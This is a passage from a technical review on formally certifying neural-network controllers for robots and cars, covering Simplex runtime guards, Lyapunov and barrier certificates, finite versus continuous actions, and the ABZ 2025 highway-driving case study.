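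Unlike a filter with a valid certificate, this method gives no guarantee. If the test flights lasted two minutes, as the monitored flights did, the repaired drone still spent about one second of each in unsafe states, down from about seven. The barrier function still broke its rate condition about 9 per cent of the time, so it isn't a certificate. Yu and colleagues say retraining could make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen.

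### What the guard itself depends on

A monitor arguably only moves the burden of proof from the network to the fallback, the state estimate and the model, all of which can fail. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing ways of designing fallbacks for ignoring how quickly the machine must get back on course. A small error in the state estimate can also cause a larger error in the car's position. In the filter example, suppose the sensor always reads 0.05 too low and the network's command is u = −x/2. The filter then applies −1.5(x − 0.05), and the car settles 0.15 from the middle, three times the sensor error.

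Jäger and colleagues show how much can depend on the model. They used Simplex to keep a wheeled delivery robot within 1 metre of its path. The switching rule predicted the robot's state after a chosen number of 0.05-second steps, and handed control to a fallback if that state was not recoverable. In simulations with the exact equations from the proof, they reversed the robot's turning command for three seconds, and predicting one step ahead kept all 4,000 runs within the limit. With the same one-step rule, the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres. It still broke the limit three times with ten steps, and stayed within it in every configuration only with 15. They found the 15-step setting by trial, so the robot's safety rests on tests rather than on the proof.

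A physical failure can also make the model wrong after the robot enters service. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may then stop working. ModelPlex, VeriPhy and Justified Speculative Control, discussed below with the highway car, therefore also check whether the machine still moves as its model predicts.

These parts, however, are easier to verify than the network. Jäger and colleagues' fallback was a short steering formula with two error variables, and a laptop computed its recoverable region in about 100 minutes. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating that work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of Simplex as limiting the network's authority, not making the network fully verifiable.

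A proof about the network would also depend on the model and state estimate. The monitor further depends on the fallback, the switching rule and acting on time, and Sha would also have engineers prove that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part. This defense of monitoring is convincing when a simple fallback exists and sensors measure the state directly, but much weaker when another neural network estimates the state from camera images, because the monitor then depends on a network that nobody has verified.

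## What changes between a few actions and continuous commands

A finite-action controller picks one of a few fixed commands, such as brake, idle or accelerate, while a continuous-action controller can output any value in a range, such as a steering angle. This difference greatly affects some steps of certification and barely affects others. Near the target, for example, having only a few actions can make a proof impossible where a continuous command would allow one.

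### Finding a command that lowers V

With a finite list of commands, V is a control-Lyapunov function if, in every state other than the target, at least one command on the list lowers it. The verifier can compute V', the rate of change of V, for each command and take the lowest value. With three commands, a counterexample is a non-target state where all three expressions for V' are zero or more, and an ordinary solver can search for such a state.

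*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) used this to find CLFs for switched systems, which have a fixed list of modes, each with its own dynamics. With dReal as the verifier, it succeeded on 18 of 20 benchmarks with two to six state variables. Later that year, their *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems* replaced dReal with a semidefinite program. This solved 13 of 14 switched benchmarks, including one with nine state variables, and cut the time for a six-variable one from 50 minutes to 9 seconds. It failed on a two-variable problem that dReal had solved in under 4 seconds. The semidefinite solver also computes with rounded numbers, so its proofs are less secure than dReal's.

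A continuous command offers infinitely many choices, but when it enters the dynamics linearly, the verifier only has to try the corners of its limits. This works whenever the limits form a polytope, a flat-sided set such as an interval or a box, because every allowed command u is then a weighted average of the corners u₁, …, uₖ, with weights w₁, …, wₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. Because V' is linear in the command,

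V'(x, u) = w₁V'(x, u₁) + … + wₖV'(x, uₖ).

If an average is negative, at least one of the averaged values must be negative, so if any allowed command lowers V, at least one corner command does too. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore treat such a machine as a switched system with one mode per corner. For the car on the cambered road, V = x² is a CLF on the same region whether the controller can use only the commands −1 and 1 or the whole range between them.

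The number of corners doubles with every additional command. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* avoids listing them by using Farkas' lemma, a rule for proving that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Write V' as a + b·u and the limits as Au ≥ c. Every allowed command then fails in state x exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

Aᵀλ = b and λ·c ≥ −a.

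For the car, the limits are u ≥ −1 and −u ≥ −1, so the multipliers must satisfy λ₁ − λ₂ = 2x and λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 2x². The smallest possible sum is 2|x|, so away from the target such multipliers exist only when |x| ≥ 1, where the car can no longer recover. The verifier must search over the multipliers as well as the state, but each command adds only two multipliers. The table compares the number of multipliers with the number of corners, and with the number of actions when each continuous command is replaced with five fixed levels.

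| Commands | Corners | Multipliers | Actions with five levels per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 625 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | 15,625 |

Having a choice of commands makes the learner's task harder, whether the commands come from a list or from the corners of a continuous range. Each counterexample requires only that V decrease at that state under at least one command, so the remaining candidates need not form a single convex set. In a four-variable problem with continuous commands, choosing candidates took 164 of the 202 seconds that Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's program ran, and on a six-variable problem the program never finished. Their later method removes the choice of commands by using a demonstrator that supplies one command for each state.

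Command limits also make a valid certificate hard to find. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) assumes that commands enter the dynamics linearly and are limited to a polytope, and still describes finding a valid barrier function as challenging. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) searches for a barrier function using a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics, then checks the result on the original equations. For a pendulum and a cart-pole, this method certified larger invariant sets than a simpler design of the same kind.

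### Commands that enter nonlinearly

*Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) uses a car model with two commands. The steering angle, u₁, changes the heading at the rate (v/L) tan u₁, and u₂ sets the acceleration. The condition for avoiding a round obstacle contains tan u₁, so it is not linear in the steering angle.

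The tangent of the steering angle u₁ adds little difficulty when the verifier only has to show that a good command exists. The tangent increases over the range of angles a car's wheels can reach, so one can treat tan u₁ as the command, convert the limits on u₁ into limits on tan u₁, and check the corners as before.

The corner argument fails when a stronger command can have a weaker effect. For example, if a driver turns the front wheels too far, the tyres slide and lose grip. Suppose steering pulls the car on the cambered road sideways by sin(135° × u) instead of u. The pull reaches its maximum of 1 at u = 2/3 and drops to 0.71 at u = 1. Checking the two corners then confirms that V = x² can fall only for |x| below 0.71, although u = −2/3 or 2/3 can lower it for all |x| below 1. The corner check still never accepts an invalid V, but it leaves out almost a third of the region. Xiao and colleagues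 mention drones as another difficult case, because a drone's dynamics may include both a command and its square, which makes a substitution harder.

They get around this by treating the rates of change of the commands as the new commands. By the chain rule, these rates enter the equations linearly even if the original commands don't. But the steering angle and acceleration then become state variables, raising the total in the car model from four to six. The limits on both become extra safety conditions, and the barrier condition needs one more derivative.

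Another option is to search for V and one particular controller together, so the verifier doesn't have to check whether some other command would work. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) does this with a polynomial controller for an aircraft with four state variables, two commands, and dynamics that are nonlinear in the commands. A trained network also fixes the command in every state, so the verifier only has to check V' for that command.

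### Bounding a finished network

A finite-action network usually computes a score for each action, and the controller picks the action with the highest score. This divides the state space into regions where the command is constant. Inside each region, the closed loop is the dynamics with a fixed number in place of u, and the verifier can ignore the network's weights.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses the controller's small set of actions to save computation. It divides the state space into cells and uses a verifier to find which actions are possible in each one. A cell with only one possible action needs no further splitting. The program splits the other cells until they reach a minimum size, and the proof must then allow for every action still possible there.

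Small errors in the computed scores are therefore often harmless. If the verifier computes each score to within 0.1 and one action's score is more than 0.2 above the others, the command is certain. If the lead is smaller, the uncertainty still doesn't matter as long as V decreases under both leading actions.

Errors in a continuous output, by contrast, directly affect the car's motion. If the verifier can bound the command u = −2x only to within 0.1, it cannot prove that V = x² falls near the middle of the lane, where |x| is at most 0.1.

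For continuous commands, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) computes the lowest and highest output in each region. Like the plain intervals in the earlier example, these bounds do not show how the command depends on the state. For u = −2x, they are enough to prove that V falls in a cell from x = a to x = b only if b is less than 2a, so covering the states from 0.01 to 0.5 takes six cells. The constant command −1 needs only one cell, because x' is then at most b − 1. To cover the same states in one cell with the continuous controller, the verifier has to bound the network and the dynamics together, so that x + u becomes −x. This is why the tutorial by Li and colleagues puts the network, the dynamics and the certificate into a single computation graph.

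The time between commands also affects the proof. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Earlier work on this system assumed one command per second. More frequent commands usually improve control, but they shrink the region that existing methods can prove safe. This happens because the verifier has to follow more steps and its errors accumulate.

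ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead verify the limiting case, where the steering changes continuously. In each cell they fit a linear formula to the network's output, bound the difference between the two, and treat that difference as a disturbance. Standard tools for differential equations can then compute where the aircraft might go. If the aircraft could leave the area where the formula is valid, they enlarge the area and repeat the calculation. Bounding the difference proved difficult for existing network verifiers.

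### Correcting a command that fails a check

A monitor for a finite-action controller can test every action and use the allowed one that the network ranks highest. It needs the network's ranking but not its weights. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, describe this method, called Justified Speculative Control, as more flexible than switching to a fallback whenever the top action fails the test. They also point out that proving the network safe in advance allows the use of networks with continuous commands or without an obvious fallback.

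For continuous commands, the usual correction is to substitute the nearest allowed command. This is easy to compute in continuous time if the command enters the dynamics linearly, because each condition then restricts commands to one side of a plane, leaving a convex set. That set may be empty, but *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a barrier filter always has a solution if the barrier function satisfies its condition with a strict inequality.

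A controller with only a few actions can have no acceptable action when a continuous-action controller still has one. The corner argument covers only one condition at a time, and when a command has to meet two conditions, the permitted values may all lie between the corners. For example, a controller limited to −1, 0 and 1 has no acceptable action if only commands from −0.9 to −0.6 meet both conditions.

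Correcting a continuous command becomes harder when the machine acts in time steps, because the safe commands may form separate ranges. Suppose the car is at x = 0 and must be at least 0.05 to either side after 0.1 seconds to miss a pothole. The command must then be at most about −0.48 or at least about 0.48. Changing the network's output from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the nearest safe command from about 0.48 to about −0.48. With only the actions −1, 0 and 1 to check, the monitor finds that −1 and 1 are safe.

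*Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) reports that such nonconvex problems can make it impractical to compute safe commands in real time. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2026) traces the difficulty to the fact that the next state only has to lie in one of several convex safe sets, not in all of them. Its filter uses the current state to choose a convex set of commands that guarantees safety, which makes the calculation easier but may exclude other safe commands.

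The tangent in the car model causes a milder problem. If the filter treats tan u₁ as the command, it minimises the change in the tangent instead of the change in the angle. Xiao and colleagues object that minimising the change in the angle makes the problem nonlinear again. For ordinary driving, using the tangent seems a minor loss, since the corrected command is safe either way, and at 20 degrees the tangent exceeds the angle in radians by only about 4 per cent.

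*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) maps the network's full range of commands onto the allowed set instead of moving only the commands outside it. One version measures how far a command lies from the centre of the allowed set, as a share of the distance to the edge of the full range, and places the new command at the same share of the distance to the edge of the allowed set. In the earlier filter example, where only commands from −1 to −0.75 are allowed, this changes −0.6 to about −0.86, while the nearest allowed command is −0.75. It also changes −0.8, which was already allowed, to −0.87. Because the method changes even allowed commands, it suits a network that trains with the mapping from the start better than a finished one.

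The mapping needs a convex allowed set with a computable centre and edges, and Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough when the set is in separate pieces. They also found that limiting each command separately can be too crude. A drone moving in a vertical plane rises according to the sum of its two thrusts and turns according to their difference. When the researchers restricted each thrust to its own interval, the calculation often had no solution.

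### When a few actions are worse

Suppose the car on the cambered road has only the commands −1, 0 and 1, and holds each one for T seconds. Solving x' = x + u gives

next state = eᵀx + (eᵀ − 1)u,

where eᵀ is e to the power T. If x is small and positive, the commands 0 and 1 move the car further from the middle. The command −1 moves it across the middle, and it ends up closer than it started only if

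x > (eᵀ − 1)/(eᵀ + 1) = tanh(T/2).

For T = 0.1, this limit is about 0.05. At any smaller nonzero distance, x² rises under all three commands. A different V would not help, because to converge, the car would eventually have to stay within 0.05 of the middle, where no command brings it closer. It can settle only if it lands exactly on zero. The best available claim is practical stability. If the controller returns 0 until the car is more than 0.05 from the middle and then steers back, the car stays within about 0.055 of the middle.

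A continuous command avoids this problem because u = −x/(1 − e⁻ᵀ), or about −10.5x, takes the car exactly to zero in one step from any state within 0.095 of the middle.

This is consistent with the corner argument, which concerns V's rate of change at a single instant. At every state between −1 and 1 except zero, either the command −1 or the command 1 lowers V at that instant. But a controller that uses only these two commands would have to switch between them infinitely fast to hold the car at the middle. Over a whole step, the change in V depends on the square of the next state, which is not linear in u and can be lowest at a command between the corners.

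Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan rule out infinitely fast switching by requiring that some mode always lower V at a specified rate. The controller keeps its current mode until V is falling more slowly than a chosen fraction of that rate, then switches to a mode that achieves the full rate. They prove that this leaves a minimum time between switches. If no mode holds the machine at the target, they aim only for a small region around it, as they did for 11 of their 14 switched benchmarks. The car has a mode, u = 0, that holds it at the middle, but it cannot meet their requirement nearby because that mode lets any small offset grow.

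Shorter holding times and weaker commands both shrink the region where V cannot fall. If s is the smallest command above zero and T is the holding time, the region extends to s · tanh(T/2). Using 21 evenly spaced commands from −1 to 1 shrinks it from 0.05 to 0.005. Holding −1, 0 or 1 for one second enlarges it to 0.46, almost half the distance to the edge of the recoverable region.

Finite actions also make it harder to certify a black-box network from samples. The command jumps at the border between two regions, so the closed loop has no Lipschitz constant there. If an engineer can see only the chosen actions, no finite number of queries can rule out a small region where the controller picks a harmful one. The supplier could reveal the network's score for each action and a proven Lipschitz constant K that holds for every score. An action that outscores all others by m at a queried state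 then remains the highest-scoring action at every state less than m/(2K) away.

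## A highway car that chooses among three actions

The shared problem at the 2025 ABZ conference, which covers mathematical methods for designing software and hardware, was a highway car driven by a neural network. Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk wrote the specification and supplied trained networks for highway-env, a traffic simulator. In the single-lane version, the network observes its own car and up to four others, then chooses to brake, idle or accelerate. The car must never hit another car. Prebet and colleagues solved this version with a safety proof that holds for trips of any length.

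Their certificate is an invariant, a condition on the positions and speeds of two cars that stays true once it is true. They derived it from the physics of braking, without a learner to search for it. Like a control-Lyapunov function (CLF), it defines a set of permitted commands in each state, and a controller that stays within the set inherits the guarantee. People prove both kinds of certificate before they fix a controller. But the invariant does not require any quantity to decrease along the car's path, as a CLF does, so it guarantees only safety.

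### The safe distance

The invariant compares the places where the two cars would come to rest. Let g be the distance between them, v the speed of the controlled car, w the speed of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The distance g runs between matching points on the two cars, so their bumpers touch when g = L. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least b, and no car can brake harder than B. If both brake now, they travel at most v²/(2b) and at least w²/(2B) before they stop. The controlled car therefore stops in time if

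g + w²/(2B) > L + v²/(2b).

If the car ahead is stationary, this is the condition for Kim's wall with a car length added.

It is enough to check the gap now and the gap once both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of those two times. In the worst case the car ahead brakes at B, and the controlled car cannot slow down faster than that. While both cars move, the gap may therefore grow and then shrink, but it cannot shrink and then grow. If the car ahead brakes less hard, the gap is only larger.

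A controller that does not brake immediately needs more room, because up to T seconds may pass before it can choose again. With acceleration a, the car first travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT, and only then starts to brake. The condition for choosing a becomes

g > L + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + (a/b + 1)(vT + aT²/2).

A separate clause covers a car that brakes gently and stops within T seconds.

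Suppose both cars are 5 metres long, drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is one second. Each car needs 90 metres to stop, so the two stopping distances cancel. Braking requires a gap above 5 metres, which any two cars have unless they touch. Idling raises the required gap to 35 metres, because the car covers another 30 before it can react. Accelerating at 5 metres per second squared adds 2 × 32.5 = 65 metres to the 5 required for braking, for a total of 70. The table shows how these gaps, in metres, change when one of the assumed values is different.

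| Situation | Brake | Idle | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| Reaction time of half a second | 5 | 20 | 36 |
| Car ahead drives at 20 m/s | 55 | 85 | 120 |
| Controlled car can rely on braking at only 3 m/s² | 65 | 95 | 152 |

If the gap is below the value for braking, the car may be unable to avoid a crash, so the theorem excludes such starting states.

When the other car is behind, the worst case is that it accelerates as hard as it can, and the controlled car escapes by accelerating too. Prebet and colleagues prove both cases, but their model contains only one other car, so it does not cover a car caught between two others, where avoiding one requires braking and avoiding the other requires accelerating.

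The condition resembles Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of distance rules for self-driving cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) had already proved that, in its own model of traffic, every controller that stays within the RSS limits avoids collisions.

### From the proof to a check on each command

Prebet and colleagues wrote their model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs whose variables can jump or follow differential equations. The program is a loop, and in each round the other car picks any acceleration within its limits, the controlled car picks a permitted one, and both cars move. The controlled car may also skip its turn if it made its last choice less than T seconds ago. The theorem is that if the two cars start with enough room to brake, they are still at least L apart after any number of rounds.

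The proof is by induction, showing that the invariant holds at the start and that every round preserves it. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, checked the argument with symbols in place of numbers, so the proof covers every reaction time, car length and braking strength that meets the stated assumptions. Checking all eight proofs in the study took about three minutes. Programs that follow a network's closed loop forward in time often guarantee safety for only seconds of driving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) set out to remove this limit in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

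The theorem concerns an abstract controller that may choose any permitted acceleration. To connect it to a real network, Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex, a method that turns the abstract controller into a formula about the state before a decision and the command after it. If an observed state and command satisfy the formula, the abstract controller could have made the same choice, so the theorem covers that choice. Checking the formula requires only the network's input and output. For a car following another, the formula reduces to the three columns of the table. Braking always passes, and the other two actions pass if the gap is large enough.

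The proof permits any acceleration from the strongest braking to the strongest acceleration, but the network picks one of three actions by score, with ties going to the slower action. Prebet and colleagues therefore also proved that a car with the full range can do everything that a car with these three actions can do. This step is fairly easy because the three actions all lie within the range. The original theorem would also support a check on a network that outputs an acceleration directly, but they did not train or verify one here, so their experiments are evidence only about networks that choose among the three actions.

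They put the ModelPlex formula to three uses:

- **VeriPhy** uses the formula as the switching rule of a Simplex architecture. Behind another car the fallback is to brake. VeriPhy normally also generates code with proved arithmetic, but the experiments used a Python version without that guarantee.
- **Justified Speculative Control**, described earlier, takes the highest-ranked action that satisfies the formula. Suppose the gap is 50 metres in the first row of the table, and the network prefers accelerating, then idling. Justified Speculative Control lets the car idle, whereas VeriPhy makes it brake.
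- **VerSAILLE** checks the network before it drives at all. The verifier has to prove that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's command satisfies the formula. In short, the invariant must imply the monitor.

The property that VerSAILLE checks concerns a single decision, so the verifier never has to follow the car through time. Proving this property still guarantees safety for unlimited time, because the first proof covers all later decisions by induction.

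Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so the squared speeds are hard for them to handle. NCubeV, developed by Teuber and colleagues, replaces the polynomial conditions with linear approximations and splits the formula into queries that an ordinary verifier can answer. It then uses exact calculation to check the regions where the approximation is inconclusive. If the property fails, NCubeV can list every region of states where it fails. Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to continuous acceleration, which the next section discusses.

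### Two networks that drove well and failed the check

The first network had two layers of 256 neurons and did not crash in 1,000 simulated trips through ordinary traffic. NCubeV then checked it with one other car on the road. In 3.6 hours it found 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations started in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking would have prevented all of them. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

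Most of the regions did not lead to a crash in simulation, but they still matter. If the controlled car accelerates while 50 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 30 metres per second, it will usually not crash. But if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible at that moment, nothing the controlled car does one second later can prevent a collision.

Prebet and colleagues also tested the two guards on 1,000 trips each, all starting in states that satisfy the invariant. In the braking test, the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car could brake only with its minimum guaranteed force. The reward is the simulator's score for good driving.

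| Traffic | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With Justified Speculative Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
| Car ahead brakes hard | Reward 5.44, 996 crashes | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy reduced the reward by about 5 per cent, while Justified Speculative Control did not measurably reduce it. The two methods earned the same reward when the car ahead was braking.

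The researchers trained the second network on more emergencies. Four fifths of the trips now started in states that satisfied the invariant, and in every control round a car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the time for a full check can grow exponentially with network size. They assumed that the car could always brake at the full 5 metres per second squared. This network completed 1,000 trips behind braking cars without a crash.

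If 1,000 randomly sampled trips all succeed, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such trips would fail. In 1.9 hours, NCubeV found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions. Simulations starting in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars.

These totals do not show whether the second network was safer than the first. The second network's check covered up to four other cars instead of one, and added the assumption that each car further ahead drives faster than the one behind it. The number of regions also does not indicate their size. Neither network could be certified on its own, so only the guarded cars in this study have a safety argument.

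### Where the simulator departs from the specification

The actions of the networks supplied with the case study did not match its specification. In the specification, braking slows the car down, but in the simulator's configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step, and a simple controller then moved the car toward that target. If the car was driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "braking" changed the target to 15 and the car sped up. No proof about the written specification could apply to such a network, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct commands for acceleration.

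Other differences between the simulator and the specification affected what those networks learned. The specification allows the car ahead to brake at full strength at any time, but the simulator's other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers designed to study traffic jams, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car its strongest brakes, although the specification guarantees only weaker ones. Trips seem to have started from a small share of the permitted states. Training under these conditions does little to teach a network to keep the distance that an emergency requires.

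In 181 of the second network's simulations in ordinary traffic, and in 40 behind braking cars, the car would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as possible, which contradicts the theorem. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's Euler steps, which move a car through each step at the speed it had at the beginning. With ten steps per second, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops after 91.5 metres instead of 90 from a speed of 30 metres per second, and after 10.5 metres instead of 10 from a speed of 10 metres per second. If the faster car follows the slower one, the simulation makes the final gap one metre too small. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

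The mismatch also weakens the results for the guards. Justified Speculative Control is supposed to check commands only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In this simulator, testing for that agreement would have switched the guard off in most states, so Prebet and colleagues reduced the test to checking whether the state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulated cars' speeds sometimes fell below zero or exceeded the limit. The absence of crashes with either guard is therefore good experimental evidence, but it does not follow from the theorem.

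Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, though they acknowledge that the reverse can be true. Here the written specification supports them. But nobody has compared the model or the simulator with a real car, and on ice a car might brake less hard than the assumed minimum.

### Other solutions to the case study

The conference volume, *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, contains five solutions. Vu (2025), one of the case study's designers, had earlier described a runtime monitor for a highway network in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* and reported that adding the RSS rules made it safer.

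Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, guarded the supplied networks, including two that were rewarded for causing collisions. Without the guard, 210 of 400 trips ended in a crash, 200 of them with those two networks. One of 800 guarded trips ended in a crash, on a three-lane road where the network could observe only the four nearest cars ahead and missed one in its own lane until it had overtaken another car. When the guard acted twice per second instead of once, 100 trips in the same setting had no crashes.

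The guard brakes whenever the gap is below the RSS distance. For the two cars in the worked example, this is 65 metres between bumpers, or 70 between matching points, the same gap required for accelerating. The guard makes the car brake between 35 and 70 metres, where the proof by Prebet and colleagues would let it idle. A stricter version assumes that the controlled car is driving at top speed toward a stationary one. With one of the ordinary networks, this guard kept the car so far back that the car covered only about 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without a guard. That network slowed the car to a stop whenever it detected no car ahead, and the guard did not intervene. Adding a rule that speeds the car up when the gap is large raised the distance to 1.44 kilometres, still without a crash.

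Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to confirm that the guard orders the car to slow down when the gap is too short. This does not prove that the car avoids collisions, because the checked model did not include the cars' motion. The supplied networks also use the target-speed actions, so an order to slow down does not necessarily brake the car at the rate the RSS formula assumes.

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, go down the network's ranked list and take the first action for which a short search finds no violation. This resembles Justified Speculative Control, but the safety rule is that the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, must never drop below two seconds. Their guard prevented collisions in simulation but slightly reduced efficiency. However, the rule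 is not an invariant, so in Kim's terms it is only a candidate. A car at 30 metres per second that is 60 metres from a stationary one just meets the limit, yet it needs 90 metres to stop at 5 metres per second squared.

*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) uses statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated trips how well a controller handles disturbances. Like random sampling, this does not give a proof that covers every state.

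*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computed a guard for a car in the same simulator that can also change lanes. The calculation took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, depending on the number of lanes and on whether the car could change its speed. The guard enforces a fixed distance of 20 metres at speeds of 20 to 29 metres per second. If both cars can brake equally hard and the reaction time is one second, the condition of Prebet and colleagues requires 30 metres to idle behind another car at 25 metres per second. The fixed distance is therefore safe only if the car ahead cannot brake as hard as the ABZ specification allows.

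## Continuous steering and speed control: what has been certified and what stands in the way

The highway networks chose among three actions in a single lane. Most driving also involves steering, and both the steering angle and the acceleration can take any value within a range. Researchers have certified networks for several parts of this task, but each proof leaves something out, such as sliding tyres, other cars or the camera.

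### Following a path that bends

The most complete proofs concern a car that follows a path at constant speed. The state is the car's sideways distance d from the path and its heading error θ, and the controller only steers. In an early example, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues trained a controller with five hidden neurons together with a barrier network with ten, and used an SMT solver to check the barrier conditions. A car starting within 1 unit of a straight path had to stay within 5 units of it.

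On a straight path, the target is a fixed point, d = 0 and θ = 0. On a bend, the direction of the path changes as the car moves, and the heading equation becomes

θ' = (v/L) tan u − vκ cos θ / (1 − κd),

where u is the steering angle and κ is the curvature of the path, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. If κ varies along the path, so do the equations, and a function V that works on one bend may fail on the next.

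In 2022, Reed, Berger and colleagues, in *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained a neural CLF for a straight path only, then calculated how sharp a bend it could handle. Their method keeps some steering in reserve. Suppose steering angles up to u_req are enough to make V fall everywhere in the region on a straight path. On a bend, the controller adds just enough steering to cancel the curvature term, which leaves the straight-path equations. The total stays within the steering limit u_max if

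|κ| ≤ (tan u_max − tan u_req) / (L + d_max),

where d_max is the largest distance from the path in the region. For their vehicle, tan u_max is 1, tan u_req is about 0.15, L is 0.3 metres and d_max is 0.8 metres. The curvature can therefore be at most 0.774 per metre, which corresponds to a radius of about 1.3 metres. Elsewhere they give the vehicle's wheelbase as 34 centimetres, and with that value the smallest radius is nearly 1.4 metres.

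The proof uses known equations and covers a ring from 0.2 to 0.8 around the target. To make the proof manageable, Reed and colleagues trained V together with the constants of one linear steering rule. They then had the solver check V for that rule, instead of checking whether at least one allowed command would work. They could not find valid functions for some larger regions.

They then tested the result on a one-eighth-scale vehicle driving at 0.5 metres per second in a room where cameras tracked its position. Choosing the command that lowers V fastest held the steering at its limits, so the vehicle kept overshooting and never settled. They replaced this rule with a program that simulates 31 steering angles and picks the one with the lowest sum of V and a steering penalty. The vehicle then converged to the path, even from some starts outside the guaranteed region. It also completed an avoidance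 manoeuvre with bends as tight as 2.5 metres in radius.

The vehicle therefore used a finite-action controller, which the proof does not fully cover. The program's horizon is 150 microseconds, during which the vehicle moves less than a tenth of a millimetre. V hardly changes in that time, so even a small steering penalty can make the program choose a command that does not lower V. To keep the guarantee, the program would also have to reject such commands.

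In simulations of a circular path with a radius of 4 metres, the method ended with an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.0003 on a straight path. The larger error is consistent with the proof, which does not cover the region within 0.2 of the target.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* certifies neural controllers for a vehicle that follows a circle with a radius of 10 metres at 2 metres per second. The curvature is constant, so the target is again a fixed point, at which a constant steering angle keeps the vehicle on the circle. Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that training often failed if both networks started from random weights, so they trained in three phases:

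1. The controller learns to imitate an LQR controller for 1,000 epochs, or rounds of training.
2. V learns to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions under that controller for 500 epochs.
3. Both networks train together for another 500 epochs, after which a mixed-integer solver checks them. If it finds counterexamples, these join the training data and the third phase starts again.

The controller had 177 trainable parameters, and the neural versions of V had between 321 and 342. The verifier had access to all of these parameters and to the equations. Every form of V passed in all five runs on the original box, which had an area of 36. The table gives the average area of the certified sublevel set before and after the box was enlarged without retraining.

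| Form of V | Area, original box | Area, enlarged box | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 seconds |
| Input-convex network, squared term added | 9.3 | 16.2 | 156 seconds |
| Input-convex network, absolute values added | 8.7 | 13.0 | 107 seconds |
| Ordinary network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 seconds |
| Ordinary network, positive by construction | 7.4 | 8.6 | 141 seconds |
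| Quadratic function | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 seconds |

After the enlargement, the quadratic function certified more than twice the area of any network, in about half the best network's time. A neural V was hardly worth using for this vehicle, although the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network did clearly better on the pendulum. The figure of 55.8 may overstate how well the quadratic function did, because its enlarged box reached heading errors of 6.4 radians on average, slightly more than a full turn, and so contains some physical headings more than once.

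The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network did better with tighter limits on how unevenly it could stretch the state space. In single runs, when the upper limit on stretching went from 2 to 32 times the lower limit, the area fell from 27.1 to 18.8 and the total time rose from 132 to 956 seconds.

### Tyres that slide

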